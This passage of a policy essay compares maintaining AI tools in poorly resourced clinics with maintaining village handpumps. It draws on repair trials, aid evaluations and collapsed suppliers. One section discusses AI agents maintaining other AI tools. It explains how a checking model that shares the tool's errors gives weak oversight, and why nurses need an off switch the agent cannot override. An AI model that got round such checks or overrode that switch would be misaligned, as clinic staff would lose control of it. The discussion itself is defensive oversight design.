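There is little field evidence on repairable AI in weak institutions, so the arguments for particular design choices rely mainly on the comparison with pumps and hospital equipment, and on how AI systems work. The table lists the four requirements for a village pump and the closest AI equivalent of each.

| Requirement for a village pump | Closest equivalent for an AI system | How well it carries over |
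|---|---|---|
| Upkeep takes minimal skills and few tools | Staff can restart the system, fix the camera, adjust a cut-off or restore an earlier version | Well for faults around the model, badly for faults in the model itself |
| Factories in the country make it, so spares are available | It runs on ordinary computers, and local experts may inspect and change the model | Well for the computer, but a fresh copy of a faulty model has the same fault |
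| It is reliable in the field | It works without internet and copes with power cuts and imperfect images | Well for outages, but coping with bad images can hide a failure |
| It is cost-effective | The budget covers checking, updates and new hardware as well as the licence | Well |

Many faults arise outside the model. The Thai nurses whose eye photographs were too poor to grade often needed a darker room, and the Scottish breast-screening AI needed a new cut-off after the X-ray software changed. Staff could make some of these corrections from a checklist, though choosing a cut-off takes data. Nobody has counted what share of AI faults are outside the model. A study like Malkin and Keane's could measure it by sending engineers to clinics and recording which skill each repair required. It would also have to examine tools that seemed to be working, because staff don't request repairs for failures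 they haven't noticed.

A worn Bush Pump that still gives some water is better than a dry one, and its users can see that the flow is weak. An AI tool that keeps working when faulty is dangerous, because a nurse cannot see that its answer is weak. The tool should therefore stop visibly when the input is poor or unfamiliar, even if some patients then need a referral, as in Thailand. This catches only some faults, because the model can be wrong even when the image is clear.

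#### Open and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. If the developer publishes them, other people can run the model, test it and, if the licence allows, change it. A nurse won't retrain a model, but a university or health ministry might, and it could also keep an exact copy of the version it had tested. If the weights are not published, only the supplier can repair the model itself.

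A weakness of open designs like the Afridev pump is that anyone can make a bad copy. Someone could also alter an open model and pass it on under the same name. A bad copy of a model is easier to detect than a bad pump, because a computer can check in seconds whether a file is identical to the approved one, while a buyer may be unable to tell good steel from bad. The check only shows that the copy is exact, so someone still has to establish that the approved version is accurate on local patients.

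#### Local and hosted models

Running a model on the clinic's own computer does not by itself make the model repairable. The PlayPump stood in the village, but only the company could open it. A local AI system with closed weights and locked settings has much the same problem, and it may stop working if it has to contact the supplier to renew a licence and can't.

The main attraction of a local model is that it works offline, though it still needs electricity. Whitehead (2026), a doctor who worked in Lagos, argues for offline models in an opinion article, *Offline-First AI Is the Only Kind That Makes Sense for Nigerian Healthcare*. A model small enough for a clinic's computer may be less accurate than a large hosted one, but it can still catch more cases where the connection is unreliable. For example, if a hosted tool catches 90% of cases but the connection is down on a fifth of working days,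 it catches 72% overall, fewer than a local tool that catches 80% every day. The hosted tool would need a connection at least 89% of the time to match the local one. The gap narrows if the clinic can store X-rays and send them later, provided it can still reach the patients.

Updates create a more difficult trade-off. A supplier cannot easily withdraw a model that runs freely on the clinic's computer, but perhaps nobody will correct it either. If a supplier fixes a dangerous fault in a hosted model, every clinic gets the correction that day. If a technician updates local copies every six months, clinics use the faulty version for three more months on average, and a clinic that no technician visits may use it indefinitely. But a harmful update also reaches every user of a hosted model at once, while it affects a local copy only after someone installs it.

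A reasonable compromise is to keep a fixed version on site, have someone outside the clinic test each update on stored local cases, and install the update only if it passes. The clinic should keep the old version in case the new one does worse. Testing delays urgent corrections, so the supplier also needs a way to tell clinics to stop using a dangerous version. The tester has to be paid, even if the design is simpler.

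#### Narrow tools, logs and a way back to paper

A tool that does one job with a checkable answer is easier to maintain than a general assistant. An outside expert can run an X-ray reader on a few hundred stored images with confirmed diagnoses and compare the results with last year's. A general assistant might be asked about anything from malaria to drug doses, and good answers to one kind of question are weak evidence about another. But the assistant may be far more useful to a nurse who works alone and sees every kind of illness. One option is to allow it only for a short list of tasks on which it has been tested.

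Readable logs make an AI system easier to repair, much as easy access to the piston makes a pump easier to repair. For each case, the log should record the input, the answer, the software version and what the nurse decided. When something goes wrong, an outside expert can look for the cause without having been there, although patients' privacy limits who may see the records. The log has to stay readable without the supplier's software, or the clinic won't be able to read its old records after it changes supplier.

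The nurse also needs to be able to switch the tool off without asking anyone, and to have another way of working when she does. For a clinic, that means paper forms, a printed treatment guide and a register that staff still know how to fill in. These are cheap, but an AI project can easily remove them for efficiency, much as PlayPumps replaced handpumps that people preferred. A clinic could work on paper for one morning a month to check whether it still has the forms and whether new nurses have ever used them.

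## Repair and monitoring supplied from outside

A clinic that cannot maintain its AI tool might get help from an organisation that looks after the same tool at many sites. Similarly, a village that cannot keep its pump working can pay a company that looks after hundreds of pumps. The company can afford mechanics, motorbikes and spare parts, and because only some of its pumps break at any one time, it can pay for each repair out of everyone's fees.

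### One mechanic for 66 pumps

One such company, FundiFix in Kenya, grew out of a trial in Kyuso, a poor, dry district east of Nairobi. The Smith School Water Programme's *From Rights to Results in Rural Water Services* (2014) describes how the Oxford group put transmitters in the handles of the district's 66 handpumps and provided a mechanic free of charge throughout 2013. The transmitters sent data on each pump's use by text message. For some pumps, the researchers checked the data every day and sent the mechanic when a pump seemed to have stopped. The other pumps had a sticker with a number for users to call.

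| | Number of repairs | Average days to repair | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 48 | 27 | 6 |
| Users phoned the mechanic | 37 | 3.7 | 3 |
| Sensor data alerted the mechanic | 74 | 2.0 | 1 |

The pre-trial figures rely on users' memories at 21 pumps, and a few very long breakdowns account for most of the 27-day average. About 7% of the failures lasted a year or more.

The mechanic seems to have mattered far more than the sensors. Average repair time fell by about 23 days where users had to phone, and by only another 1.7 days where the researchers acted on sensor data. That difference is uncertain, because the researchers did not randomly assign pumps to the two groups and at least eight of the stickers had been removed. The trial also had no comparison group without the mechanic.

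In a second trial, in Kwale County on the coast, two mechanics and a manager maintained 200 pumps. *The Impact of Rapid Handpump Repairs on Diarrhea Morbidity in Children* (Thomson, Stoler and colleagues, 2024) reports that this team finished 90% of repairs within three days. The service took on only pumps that already worked, so the trial is not evidence that a paid team can revive abandoned ones. Of the 626 pumps found in the area, 275 had not worked at all in the previous year.

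Thomson and colleagues also asked 840 households about their children's health. Where the mechanics had always fixed the pump within 24 hours, 5.7% of households reported a child with diarrhoea in the past two weeks. The share was about 13% where the slowest repair had taken two days, and also where it had taken longer. The fast group had only 123 households, seven of which reported diarrhoea, and they may have differed from the rest in ways the survey did not measure. If the result is right, though, a company could meet a three-day repair target every time without preventing any illness. An AI help desk could also answer every call on time without the tool's diagnoses getting any better.

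The researchers turned the Kwale service into an independent company at the end of 2015. Under the contract in FundiFix's booklet *The FundiFix model*, a community signs up for a year and pays monthly in advance by mobile phone. If a repair takes more than three days, the community gets a month free. The guarantee covers only "normal" faults in the pump and excludes problems with the water source, according to the British Geological Survey's *Case Study Insurance Style Handpump Maintenance Kenya*. A pump on a poor borehole can therefore give very little water without the company breaching the contract. A clinic could end up with a similar guarantee for its AI tool that covers whether the software runs but not whether it suits the clinic's patients.

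FundiFix now has 15 employees and manages water systems for over 70,000 people in two counties, according to UKRI's *Smart Handpump data helps deliver reliable drinking water*.

### Who pays

Pump repairs in Kyuso cost about $62 each in 2013, or $127 per pump over the year. A single village would have found this hard to budget for, because 30% of the pumps needed no repairs while one needed eleven, at a total of $649. Pooling makes the cost more predictable. If pumps break independently, the yearly bill for 100 of them varies only a tenth as much, relative to its average, as the bill for one.

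When the free year ended, 89% of the communities said they wanted to keep the service. They offered an average of $250 a year per pump, about twice what the repairs had cost. Actual payments have been much lower. FundiFix's customers paid just over $15,000 in 2019, covering 15–20% of its direct costs, according to *Rural Water Utilities in Uganda Assuring Universal access and reliable functionality* (2021). UPGro's *Sustainable Rural Water Services for All in Sub-Saharan Africa* warns that even when repairs are quick, fewer than half of eligible communities may sign up.

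Companies that maintain rural water points in Africa have difficulty covering their costs from user payments. *Performance-based Funding for Reliable Rural Water Services in Africa* (McNicholl, Hope and colleagues, 2019) reports a year of figures from FundiFix and four other operators in Burkina Faso, the Central African Republic, Kenya and Uganda. The five operators maintained over 2,800 handpumps and taps for about a million people, and the water points worked 94% of the time. Users paid about $310,000 in 2018, roughly a quarter of the cost, which left a shortfall of about $890,000. Handpumps lost money in every area, while some piped systems broke even or came close. The operators supplied the data, and McNicholl and colleagues could not verify it independently.

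The whole service cost about $1.20 per person per year, a small sum for a government. Some governments and donors now pay operators according to their results. A trust fund in Kenya pays FundiFix this way. Uptime Global's *Strategy to 100 Million* (2026) reports that its payment fund has paid operators more than $10 million.

Some of the newer contracts cover schools and clinics, the kinds of institution that are also receiving AI. The 100 Million Initiative's *Annual Update* (2026) reports that the Bangladeshi government is co-funding a six-year contract for 1,174 schools and clinics in Khulna district and has approved a second district. In Zambia, a pilot at 100 schools and health facilities has led to plans for 980 more. The organisations behind these contracts are also starting to measure water safety, which users cannot see, and to base part of an operator's pay on it.

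Users' opinions may not be a good basis for payment. *A New Model for Rural Water Infrastructure in Kenya* (Gamba, 2025) describes a one-year pilot in Turkana County that Gamba's consultancy helped design. A private company maintained 60 solar-powered water systems for about $240,000, nearly all of it from donors and the county. The share of these systems contaminated with *E. coli* fell from 26% to 5%. One of the 60 had to be rebuilt, against two of the 22 in a comparison group. Yet only 28% of users were satisfied, against 65% in the comparison group. Gamba suspects the pilot raised people's hopes and late repairs then disappointed them. In Nigeria, by contrast, health workers liked AI advice that had done little for their patients.

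### The sensor trial in Rwanda

A trial in Rwanda used sensors to monitor handpumps. Living Water International, the charity that maintained the pumps, often did not hear about breakdowns. In *GSM-enabled sensors for monitoring handpumps to improve water services in Rwanda*, Cohen (2016) reports that communities felt that foreigners had installed the pumps and that they themselves were not responsible for reporting faults. News of even a visible failure may therefore take a long time to reach the people who could repair it.

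In *Evaluating Cellular Instrumentation on Rural Handpumps to Improve Service Delivery* (2015), Nagel, Beach and colleagues fitted sensors to 181 pumps and compared three ways of maintaining the pumps over seven months. Only the "ambulance" team could see the sensor data.

| Arrangement | Pumps | Median days to repair | Average share of time working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual service: part-time staff respond to requests | 84 | 152 | 68% |
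| Circuit rider: a technician visits every pump in turn | 50 | 57 | 73% |
| Ambulance: sensor data sends out a repair team | 47 | 21 | 91% |

The ambulance arrangement did much better, but the sensors may not be the reason. *Remote Monitoring of Handpump Functionality* (The Water Institute at UNC, 2018) points out that only this group had a dedicated team that responded to every breakdown. The usual service's staff had other duties, such as installing new pumps, and worked in a different part of the country. A dedicated team with an ordinary phone line might have done as well. Even with automatic alerts, half the repairs took about three weeks or longer, so most of the remaining delay was probably spent waiting for people and parts.

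Each sensor cost about $500, lasted about two years and needed $115 of servicing a year. That comes to $365 per pump per year, nearly three times the combined cost of repairs and data in Kyuso. Nagel and colleagues still found that the cost per working pump was similar under all three arrangements, because the one with sensors kept more pumps working.

The sensors needed maintenance too. Cohen reports that moisture and the pumps' moving parts damaged some sensors, and that batteries ran down sooner than expected. The Rwandan government was meant to take over the sensors and pay for the data, but it had not done so by the end of the pilot.

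### Sending mechanics before the pump breaks

A maintenance service also has to decide where to send its mechanics next. Zhai, Parker and colleagues studied this in *Keep the Water Flowing*, using 47,240 records from charities in three countries. Fisherman's Rest in Malawi telephones every community every three months and sends mechanics to the broken pumps. Water for Good in the Central African Republic sends mechanics on fixed tours without knowing which pumps have failed. The Relief Society of Tigray in Ethiopia combines scheduled visits with calls from communities.

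Zhai and colleagues built a model that divides the pumps into clusters and repeatedly selects which cluster mechanics should visit next, to minimize expected downtime. Each choice depends on how many pumps in each cluster people have reported broken and how long ago a mechanic last went there. The longer the gap between visits, the more likely a pump is to have failed, at a rate estimated from the charities' records. On each visit, the mechanics repair the broken pumps and replace worn parts in the working ones. Parts for this preventive maintenance cost $12.50 per pump, compared with $60.60 for a major repair.

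Across nine cases, the model's schedules cut downtime by an average of 41.4%, ranging from 7.1% to 61.9%. Spending on fuel and parts fell in seven cases and rose by 16% and 19% in the two from the Central African Republic. For three cases, the table separates the effect of preventive maintenance from that of better scheduling.

| Total days of downtime | Current practice | Preventive maintenance added | Better schedule as well |
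|---|---|---|---|
| Somba, Malawi, 2019 (201 pumps) | 12,335 | 6,270 | 6,090 |
| Berbérati, Central African Republic, 2022 (693 pumps) | 16,513 | 12,427 | 7,478 |
| Western Zone, Ethiopia, March to October 2020 (398 pumps) | 21,682 | 15,457 | 11,481 |

In Somba, nearly all of the gain came from replacing worn parts. In Berbérati, more than half came from rescheduling visits, because mechanics had been going to some small clusters too often and larger ones too rarely.

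These modelled gains are probably too high. The estimates of downtime under current practice exceed the downtime the charities recorded. Against the recorded downtime, the three reductions would be 45%, 50% and 40% instead of 51%, 55% and 47%. The model also assumes that a pump works perfectly after every visit. Its costs leave out the mechanics' salaries, although the mechanics in Berbérati would have to service pumps 1,468 times a year instead of 957.

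The smallest gains, 7% and 9%, were in Malawi in 2022. By then, Fisherman's Rest had trained villagers to do repairs, and villagers in Somba were doing more major repairs themselves, up from 17 in 2019 to 43. Zhai and colleagues think this left less for outside maintenance to improve. Training may be a cheaper way to get some of the same benefit, at least for faults that villagers can see and fix.

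### When a faster alarm helps

Zhai and colleagues used simulations with made-up data to test how much it helps to know which pumps are broken. When mechanics had time to spare, sending them to the reported breakdowns worked best. When there were more breakdowns than they could handle, visiting clusters of pumps in rotation worked better, because most pumps then needed attention, reported or not. More information also made little difference when a charity cared only about saving money. The researchers advise charities with few resources to spend on more mechanics, more reliable pumps and cheaper major repairs before data.

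A standard formula from queueing theory helps to explain this. If breakdowns happen at random and repairs vary randomly in length, the average wait for a single mechanic is

wait = b / (1 − b) × average length of a job

where b is the share of the time that the mechanic is busy. For jobs that take a day on average, the wait grows quickly as the mechanic's spare time runs out.

| Mechanic busy | Average wait before work starts |
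|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 1 day |
| 80% | 4 days |
| 90% | 9 days |
| 95% | 19 days |

If villagers take three days to report a fault and the mechanic is busy 95% of the time, it takes 23 days to get from breakdown to repair. Sensors that report faults immediately would cut this to 20 days. Adding a second mechanic instead would cut the wait for a mechanic to about a third of a day and the total to just over four days. The Kyuso mechanic was busy about half the time. This spare capacity helps to explain the fast repairs, though it might look wasteful.

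An AI maintenance team would have the same problem if it received more alerts than it could investigate. But the finding about pumps applies only partly to AI. A silent fault in an AI tool may go unreported for 180 days instead of three, so an alert could save much more time. An alert about a dry pump also doesn't restore the water, whereas a clinic that learns its AI tool has become unreliable can stop using it the same day. The warning is therefore useful even if nobody can repair the tool, as long as the clinic has a tolerable fallback.

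A team that waits for clinics to call would miss most silent faults. Zhai and colleagues assume that communities report a pump only when it gives no water. They did not measure this, but the charities they worked with described it. One said that a slow pump is not a village's priority while it still gives water. A clinic would probably call about a blank screen but not about a tool that had become slightly less accurate.

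Calls also direct help to the places that are easiest to reach. The Ethiopian records include 144 visits to communities that had already looked for help elsewhere, such as from a private mechanic. About 42% were in one cluster along a main road, which the charity visited four times when the model recommended two. *Determinants of rural hand-pump functionality through maintenance provision* (Fink, Chintalapati and colleagues, 2022) analysed over 16,000 maintenance visits in the Central African Republic and found that pumps near towns and near other pumps were more likely to work. An AI team should therefore check some clinics at random, including those that never complain.

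### Who could look after AI at many clinics

Several kinds of organisation could provide this service for AI. Trials have not compared them, so the table compares them by what each would normally have access to and who would normally pay it.

| Organisation | What it can see | What it can fix | Who pays | Whose interest it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional hub | Logs and test results from dozens of clinics, and their rooms and machines on visits | Cameras, settings, cut-offs, staff training | Clinics, with a subsidy | The clinics', if they can leave; otherwise mainly the funder's |
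| Ministry team | Laboratory results, disease figures, complaints | Guidelines and contracts; it can also order a tool switched off everywhere | Taxpayers or donors | Patients', but also that of the officials who chose the tool |
| Hospital network | Its own patients' records, sometimes with the final diagnosis | Settings, staffing, choice of product | Member hospitals | The network's, and small members may come last |
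| Supplier | Inputs, answers and versions at every connected site, but rarely the true diagnosis | The model itself, for all customers | Customers, through the licence | The supplier's own, including future sales |
| Independent testing body | Accuracy on its own set of cases | Nothing directly, but it can warn buyers | Governments, donors or suppliers | Buyers', but less reliably if suppliers pay |

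A hub can pool results from many clinics, which in the tuberculosis example cut the time needed to detect a shared decline from months to days. It can also send someone to find out why one clinic's X-rays are too dark. But it cannot repair the model if the supplier keeps it closed. The supplier can correct the model for everyone, but it may never learn that one clinic's machine is faulty, and it loses sales if it announces a decline. An independent testing body could find that a product works well on the body's own test images and miss both the shared decline and the faulty machine.

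The evidence is strongest for hospital networks. In the American survey described earlier, hospitals in a larger system were much more likely than independent ones to monitor most of their models. In India, the Aravind network of eye hospitals worked with its supplier, Google, to provide quarterly specialist checks that no single rural site could have arranged. However, Grande Ronde Hospital in Oregon found that belonging to a network does not guarantee a say in its decisions.

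Ministries can stop a bad tool, but their own figures may hide the problem, as India's official figures hid broken handpumps. A ministry team would need to collect its own random sample instead of relying on reports from the offices that run the tools.

Payment by results would also have to work differently for AI. FundiFix's free month works as a penalty because villagers know which day the pump broke. When an AI tool develops a silent fault, the maintainer may be the only one who knows when it began, so a penalty for slow repair would give the maintainer a reason to record the fault late. Paying for each repair would reward the maintainer for finding trivial faults. The Kyuso researchers recommended paying mechanics for long-term performance for this reason. A better contract would base part of the payment on the tool's accuracy in a random sample of cases, which a different organisation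 would select and check.

Insurance like FundiFix's also works less well when every site can fail at once. This rarely happens with pumps, but a bad update can affect a hundred clinics in an hour. A hub's fees can cover local faults, such as broken cameras and wrong settings. The supplier's contract should cover faults in the shared model, because only the supplier can correct them and one correction may serve every clinic.

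Water programmes give some idea of how many staff a hub might need. In Kwale, three people looked after 200 pumps. In Kyuso, the mechanic spent almost as long travelling to a pump and back as repairing it. An AI team could do much of its work from an office, so each person might serve more sites, but someone would still have to visit when the fault lay in a room, a machine or the way staff used the tool. Bilal Mateen, chief AI officer of the health organisation PATH, argues in *When developing AI for health, scale needs rails* that the future of African health AI depends as much on "boring infrastructure" as on bold investment. A paid maintenance team is a good example of that infrastructure.

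### Using AI to maintain AI

Many of these jobs may not need people. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can now find and fix faults in ordinary software with little help. An agent could read the logs of a thousand clinics every night and notice that one had started entering temperatures in Fahrenheit. It could run stored test cases after every update, restore the previous version if the results got worse, and explain the problem to the nurse in her own language. Serving the thousandth clinic would cost little more than serving the tenth. Institutions without data staff would gain the most, because they now have nobody to do this work.

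This argument is probably right about the office work of maintenance, and it weakens the case for putting a data scientist in every district. The saving depends on how much of the maintenance is office work. In Kyuso, data made up 27% of the cost of maintaining a pump, so free data would have lowered the yearly cost only from $127 to about $93. The rest was spent on parts, transport and the mechanic. AI tools need more office work than pumps do, but they also need tests on patients, and an agent cannot do the physical parts of those tests, such as taking a sputum sample.

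Those tests supply information that the clinic's records do not contain. In the tuberculosis example, the records do not list the missed patients as cases, so even a very capable agent could not find them there. An agent could make the search cheaper by choosing which unflagged people to test, but someone would still have to find those people, collect the samples and get them to a laboratory.

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, which is fast and cheap but can fail if the two make the same mistakes. Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no answers to 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A second model, which also gets 100 wrong, checks its work.

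| | Errors are independent | Models share 80 of their errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 90% | 90% |
| Cases on which they disagree | 180 | 40 |
| The tool's errors that the checker catches | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Errors on which both models agree | 10 | 80 |

The pair that shares errors is much less safe, but it looks better to anyone who watches only the rate of disagreement. Testing the checker alone would not expose the problem, since its accuracy is 90% in both columns. People therefore need to compare some of the models' agreed answers with confirmed outcomes. With 80 shared errors among 960 agreed cases, a random sample of 50 would contain at least one error about 99% of the time. A rare disease would require a far larger sample, because most of the agreed cases would be healthy people whom both models had correctly passed.

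A checking model from a different supplier may help, but models trained on similar data can make similar errors. A check that uses different information is safer. For example, a sputum test does not depend on the X-ray, so a blurred image cannot affect its result. In the 2026 proposal described earlier, clinicians audit a random sample of one model's judgements of another. This also adds outside information, provided the clinicians examine the patient or see later results instead of reviewing only the models' inputs.

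An agent could also have the power to switch off a faulty tool, which would be sensible for clear faults such as blank images or an unapproved version. A suspected fall in accuracy is harder to handle, because the right choice depends on how well the clinic can manage without the tool. If the tool now catches 80% of cases instead of 90%, and the nurse would catch 50% without it, switching it off would do more harm than good. The clinic's fallback may also change from week to week as staff leave or the road to the hospital floods, so someone who knows the clinic should make the decision and answer to patients for it.

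An agent that can change settings at a thousand clinics can also spread a mistake to all of them. It should try each change at a few sites first and wait for results before going further. The supplier may update the agent too without notice, so somebody has to test it on stored cases, as they would test the tool it maintains. The nurse needs an off switch that the agent cannot override.

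## What happens when the sponsor or supplier leaves

Outside support for an AI tool lasts only as long as someone pays for it. Donors usually fund a project for a few years and expect the local institution to take over. Suppliers can go bankrupt, leave a market or withdraw a product. Aid agencies have handed over wells, clinics and farm programmes for decades. Few went back to see what remained, but the follow-up studies that exist are a useful guide to what is likely to last after an AI sponsor leaves.

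### Going back after a project has closed

Most aid projects end with a final evaluation, which compares results with targets while the project's staff and money are still there or have just gone. An ex-post evaluation, done some years later, examines what still works without them.

Ex-post evaluations are rare. Valuing Voices' *Grow the .002% of all global development projects* describes a search of the document database of USAID, the US government's aid agency until 2025. More than 900 documents carried labels such as "ex-post" or "post closure", but only 12 in 20 years reported fieldwork done after a project had ended. Most of the others only recommended that someone return later. Japan's aid agency is the main exception. It has done more than 2,500 ex-post evaluations since 1993, usually three years after a project closes and sometimes again after seven.

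The 0.002% in the title is unreliable. Valuing Voices, a consultancy that campaigns for ex-post evaluation, took about 400 American projects in Mali in one year and multiplied them by 70 years, 100 countries and 39 donors. This counts a five-year project five times and assumes that every donor runs as many projects as the United States. *Fostering Values-Driven Sustainability Through an Ex-Post Evaluation Capacities Lens* (Cekan/ova, 2023), a journal article by the consultancy's founder, makes the safer claim that far less than 1% of projects are evaluated after they end. One reason is that a project's budget closes when the project does, leaving no money for a return visit. Valuing Voices suspects that fear of admitting failure matters even more.

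*Sustaining Development* (Rogers and Coates, 2015) followed 12 food-security projects in Bolivia, Honduras, India and Kenya. Charities such as CARE and World Vision ran the projects, and USAID funded both the projects and the study. The researchers interviewed people when the projects closed and again one and two years later. Two to three years after closure, they repeated each project's final household survey to compare the same measures. They had no comparison areas, so they could not prove that the projects had caused the changes.

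Some gains lasted or grew after the projects closed, and others disappeared. Reductions in child stunting mostly lasted. But in the areas of Honduras where the charity ADRA worked, rates of crop sales and use of improved farming methods were high at closure and fell to low levels within two years. In World Vision's areas, fewer farmers were selling crops at closure, but sales then held steady or rose. Across the projects, the size of a gain at closure did not predict whether it would last.

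Rogers and Coates concluded that lasting results need a continuing source of resources, the technical and managerial capacity to do the work, and a reason for people to keep doing it. Every project in the study that kept its results had all three in place before it closed. Links to other bodies, such as a health ministry or a commercial buyer, were usually necessary too. In Honduras, all the communities studied had a working volunteer health worker when the projects ended. At the follow-up, 90–97% of those with a government health programme still had one, compared with 47–62% of those without.

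Piped water projects in Bolivia and Honduras met the conditions. Households wanted the water and paid for it, the fees covered maintenance, and the projects had trained the water committees. Two years later, the water still flowed, but the committees had stopped testing its quality. They had the money and skill to arrange tests, but the charities had arranged them until the projects ended. Users also saw no need to treat water that looked clean, and they disliked the taste of chlorine.

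The same could easily happen to an AI tool after handover. The clinic would keep the part of the service that staff and patients can see and drop the accuracy checks, which nobody would miss.

USAID's *What Does It Take to Sustain Water, Sanitation, and Hygiene Outcomes?* summarises evaluations the agency commissioned of six water and sanitation projects, three to ten years after they had closed. In the three countries with figures on rural water points, between 44% and 65% of the points still worked after four to eight years. The samples were small, with 54 points in Ethiopia, 46 in Mozambique and 169 in Senegal. In most places, the evaluators had no survey from the end of the project, so they assumed that every point had worked then.

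The evidence from Madagascar is stronger because the evaluators repeated the project's final survey in the same villages. In three years, the share of households using a latrine fell from 69% to 45%, which was still higher than before the project. Of 69 villages that had once qualified as free of open defecation, two still did.

City water companies did better. Indonesian utilities still used the project's manuals and meter-reading methods seven years later, and six of the eight had connected a larger share of their population. USAID observes that successes often lasted where local capacity was higher at the start. This is discouraging, because the clinics and offices that need the most help are the least likely to keep what a project gives them.

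### Why results at closure misled

A result measured when a project closes includes the sponsor's own work. Some of the charities in the food-security study arranged transport and buyers for farmers until the project ended. Farm incomes were therefore at their highest when the evaluators measured them, but the farmers had never negotiated a sale themselves. In Kenya and Honduras, mothers brought their children for regular weighing partly because the projects gave out food, and attendance fell when the food stopped. Attendance held up better in Bolivia, where the government began paying mothers to attend.

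Sponsors also had little reason to look further ahead. USAID judged its food projects by what they achieved before closure, which favours whatever raises the final figures, including free goods and services that nobody will provide afterwards. Later shocks, such as a drought in Kenya and a fall in coffee prices in Honduras, also affected results. Chance probably plays a part too, because a project that happens to have a good last year will look better at closure than it usually is, and its later results will tend to be worse.

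While an AI pilot runs, the sponsor's engineers fix the connection, adjust the cut-off and notice when staff ignore alerts. In the Penda clinics in Kenya, clinicians resolved more of the serious alerts only after managers began coaching them and tracking their responses. Accuracy measured in the last month of such a pilot therefore reflects the work of the sponsor's team as well as the tool.

A sponsor could learn more by withdrawing its help before it leaves. Kenyan savings groups kept going and even spread after their project ended, and most had been running on their own well before then. With a clinic's AI tool, the sponsor might stop all assistance for the last six months but keep measuring accuracy, and resume helping if the clinic could not cope. If the clinic's own checks stopped during that time, the sponsor could still find out why.

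### When the supplier fails

Babyl, the Rwandan service of the British company Babylon Health, gave patients medical advice by mobile phone. AI chatbots sorted patients by the urgency of their symptoms, and nurses and doctors held the consultations. *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (Furere, Absolomon and colleagues) reports that Babyl reached 450 of the country's 510 primary health facilities. Babyl signed a ten-year agreement with the government in 2020 and reported 2.8 million users by the end of 2022.

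The parent company was meanwhile running out of money. allAfrica reports that the company lost its stock exchange listing in June 2023, failed to complete a rescue merger and closed its American business in August. In The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare*, Babyl's managing director said the service remained operational. A former employee told allAfrica that it stopped around 7 September, three and a half years into the ten-year agreement. The health ministry said it was in talks with Babyl and advised people to go to their nearest health facility.

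This ending was easy to notice, because a patient who called would have found nobody there. Patients could also still go to the health centres, which Babyl had worked alongside and not replaced. But staff at the centres had told Furere and colleagues that they could not see the records of Babyl consultations, so a nurse who took over one of Babyl's patients would probably have had to start from what the patient remembered.

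Accounts differ on why the service ended. Furere and colleagues write that it halted for a redesign, and conclude that many problems contributed, including poor integration with the health system. But they did their interviews between October 2022 and January 2023, before the closure was announced, so these are better evidence of what users found difficult than of why Babyl stopped. *Evaluating the digital health technology landscape in sub-Saharan Africa* attributes the closure to the finances of the parent company, Babylon, which fits the timing. Better integration would have made the loss easier to manage but could not have kept Babylon solvent. The government has since introduced its own digital health system, e-Ubuzima, according to Mulisa, Mutabazi and colleagues.

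The Los Angeles school district, the second-largest in the United States, hired a start-up called AllHere to build "Ed", a chatbot that would answer families' questions about grades, tests and attendance. EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024) puts the contract at about $6 million over five years. The district launched Ed in March 2024 and shut it down less than three months later, on 14 June, after paying $3 million, according to Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD's highly touted AI chatbot to help students fails to deliver* (2024). By then AllHere was in financial collapse. The company filed for bankruptcy that September, and federal prosecutors later charged its founder with defrauding investors.

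Families could still get some of the information, but not through the chatbot. The district also told LAist that it still owned Ed and that the chatbot would return once there was again a "human in the loop" (*Communities demand transparency after Ed, LAUSD's AI chatbot, fails*). Few people seem to have lost anything they depended on. Government Technology reported that most schools did not have the system, and that it was hard to find students or staff who had used any part of it.

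The district at least had the authority and staff to switch the chatbot off, and it did so openly. But it said it had known of no red flags about the company's finances, and a small school district would be even less likely to examine a supplier's accounts. A whistleblower had raised concerns about how AllHere handled pupils' data, according to Education Week (2026). When a supplier collapses, its customers may have to find out who holds their records while the employees who know are losing their jobs.

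Both services ran on their suppliers' systems, so their failure was easy to notice. If a supplier of locally installed software goes bankrupt, the clinic using it may not notice. It would still get a score for every X-ray, but nobody would correct faults in the software or send warnings about them.

### When the donor stops paying

In 2025 the US government closed USAID, and other Western governments cut their aid. USAID had funded health programmes and their data systems in many poor countries. The effects on those systems are poorly documented, and there is no known count of how many stopped, shrank or found a new sponsor. USAID had also commissioned both of the ex-post studies described above, so its closure may leave less money for studying these effects.

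Earlier withdrawals suggest what to look for. The Kenyan projects had trained volunteer health workers and expected the government to supervise them. In some cases, officials did not know of the plan, and the offices meant to take over lacked the money and staff. By the follow-up, the volunteers were "active in name only". A register of health workers would still have listed them, but they had no refresher training, could not replace weighing scales or growth charts, and spent far less time with families.

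A donor to an AI project may pay for the software licence, the internet connection, a data officer and the laboratory tests that reveal missed cases. Staff will notice at once if the licence or the connection lapses. If the data officer leaves, the tool will keep giving the same kind of answers, and only the reports on its accuracy will stop. A local manager who is short of money has good reason to cut the data officer and the laboratory tests first, because patients and staff will not complain. The tool is therefore more likely to fail unnoticed after a donor leaves than after the company hosting it collapses.

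Aid cuts may also increase the number of clinics in this position. Adegoke (2026), in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, writes that the cuts have led donors such as the Gates Foundation to look for approaches that promise greater efficiency for less money, and that nobody has tested whether AI can make up for lost aid. Some of the places that receive AI for this reason will have just lost the staff who could have overseen it.

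### When a government blocks the model or the supplier retires it

A supplier can lose the right to provide a model even if it is financially sound and has a paying customer. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The company restored them on 1 July, 19 days later. It is unclear whether any clinic, school or public office lost a tool in that time.

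Users who lost those two models could turn to older ones or to other suppliers. A programmer would notice the withdrawal because requests to the models would fail, but whether a nurse noticed would depend on how the tool's developer had planned for an outage. Many developers set their software to switch to a second model when the first does not respond. This keeps the service running, but a model nobody has tested on the clinic's patients may start answering without the nurse's knowledge. A tool would avoid this if it displayed the name of the model behind each answer, or stopped when no tested model was available.

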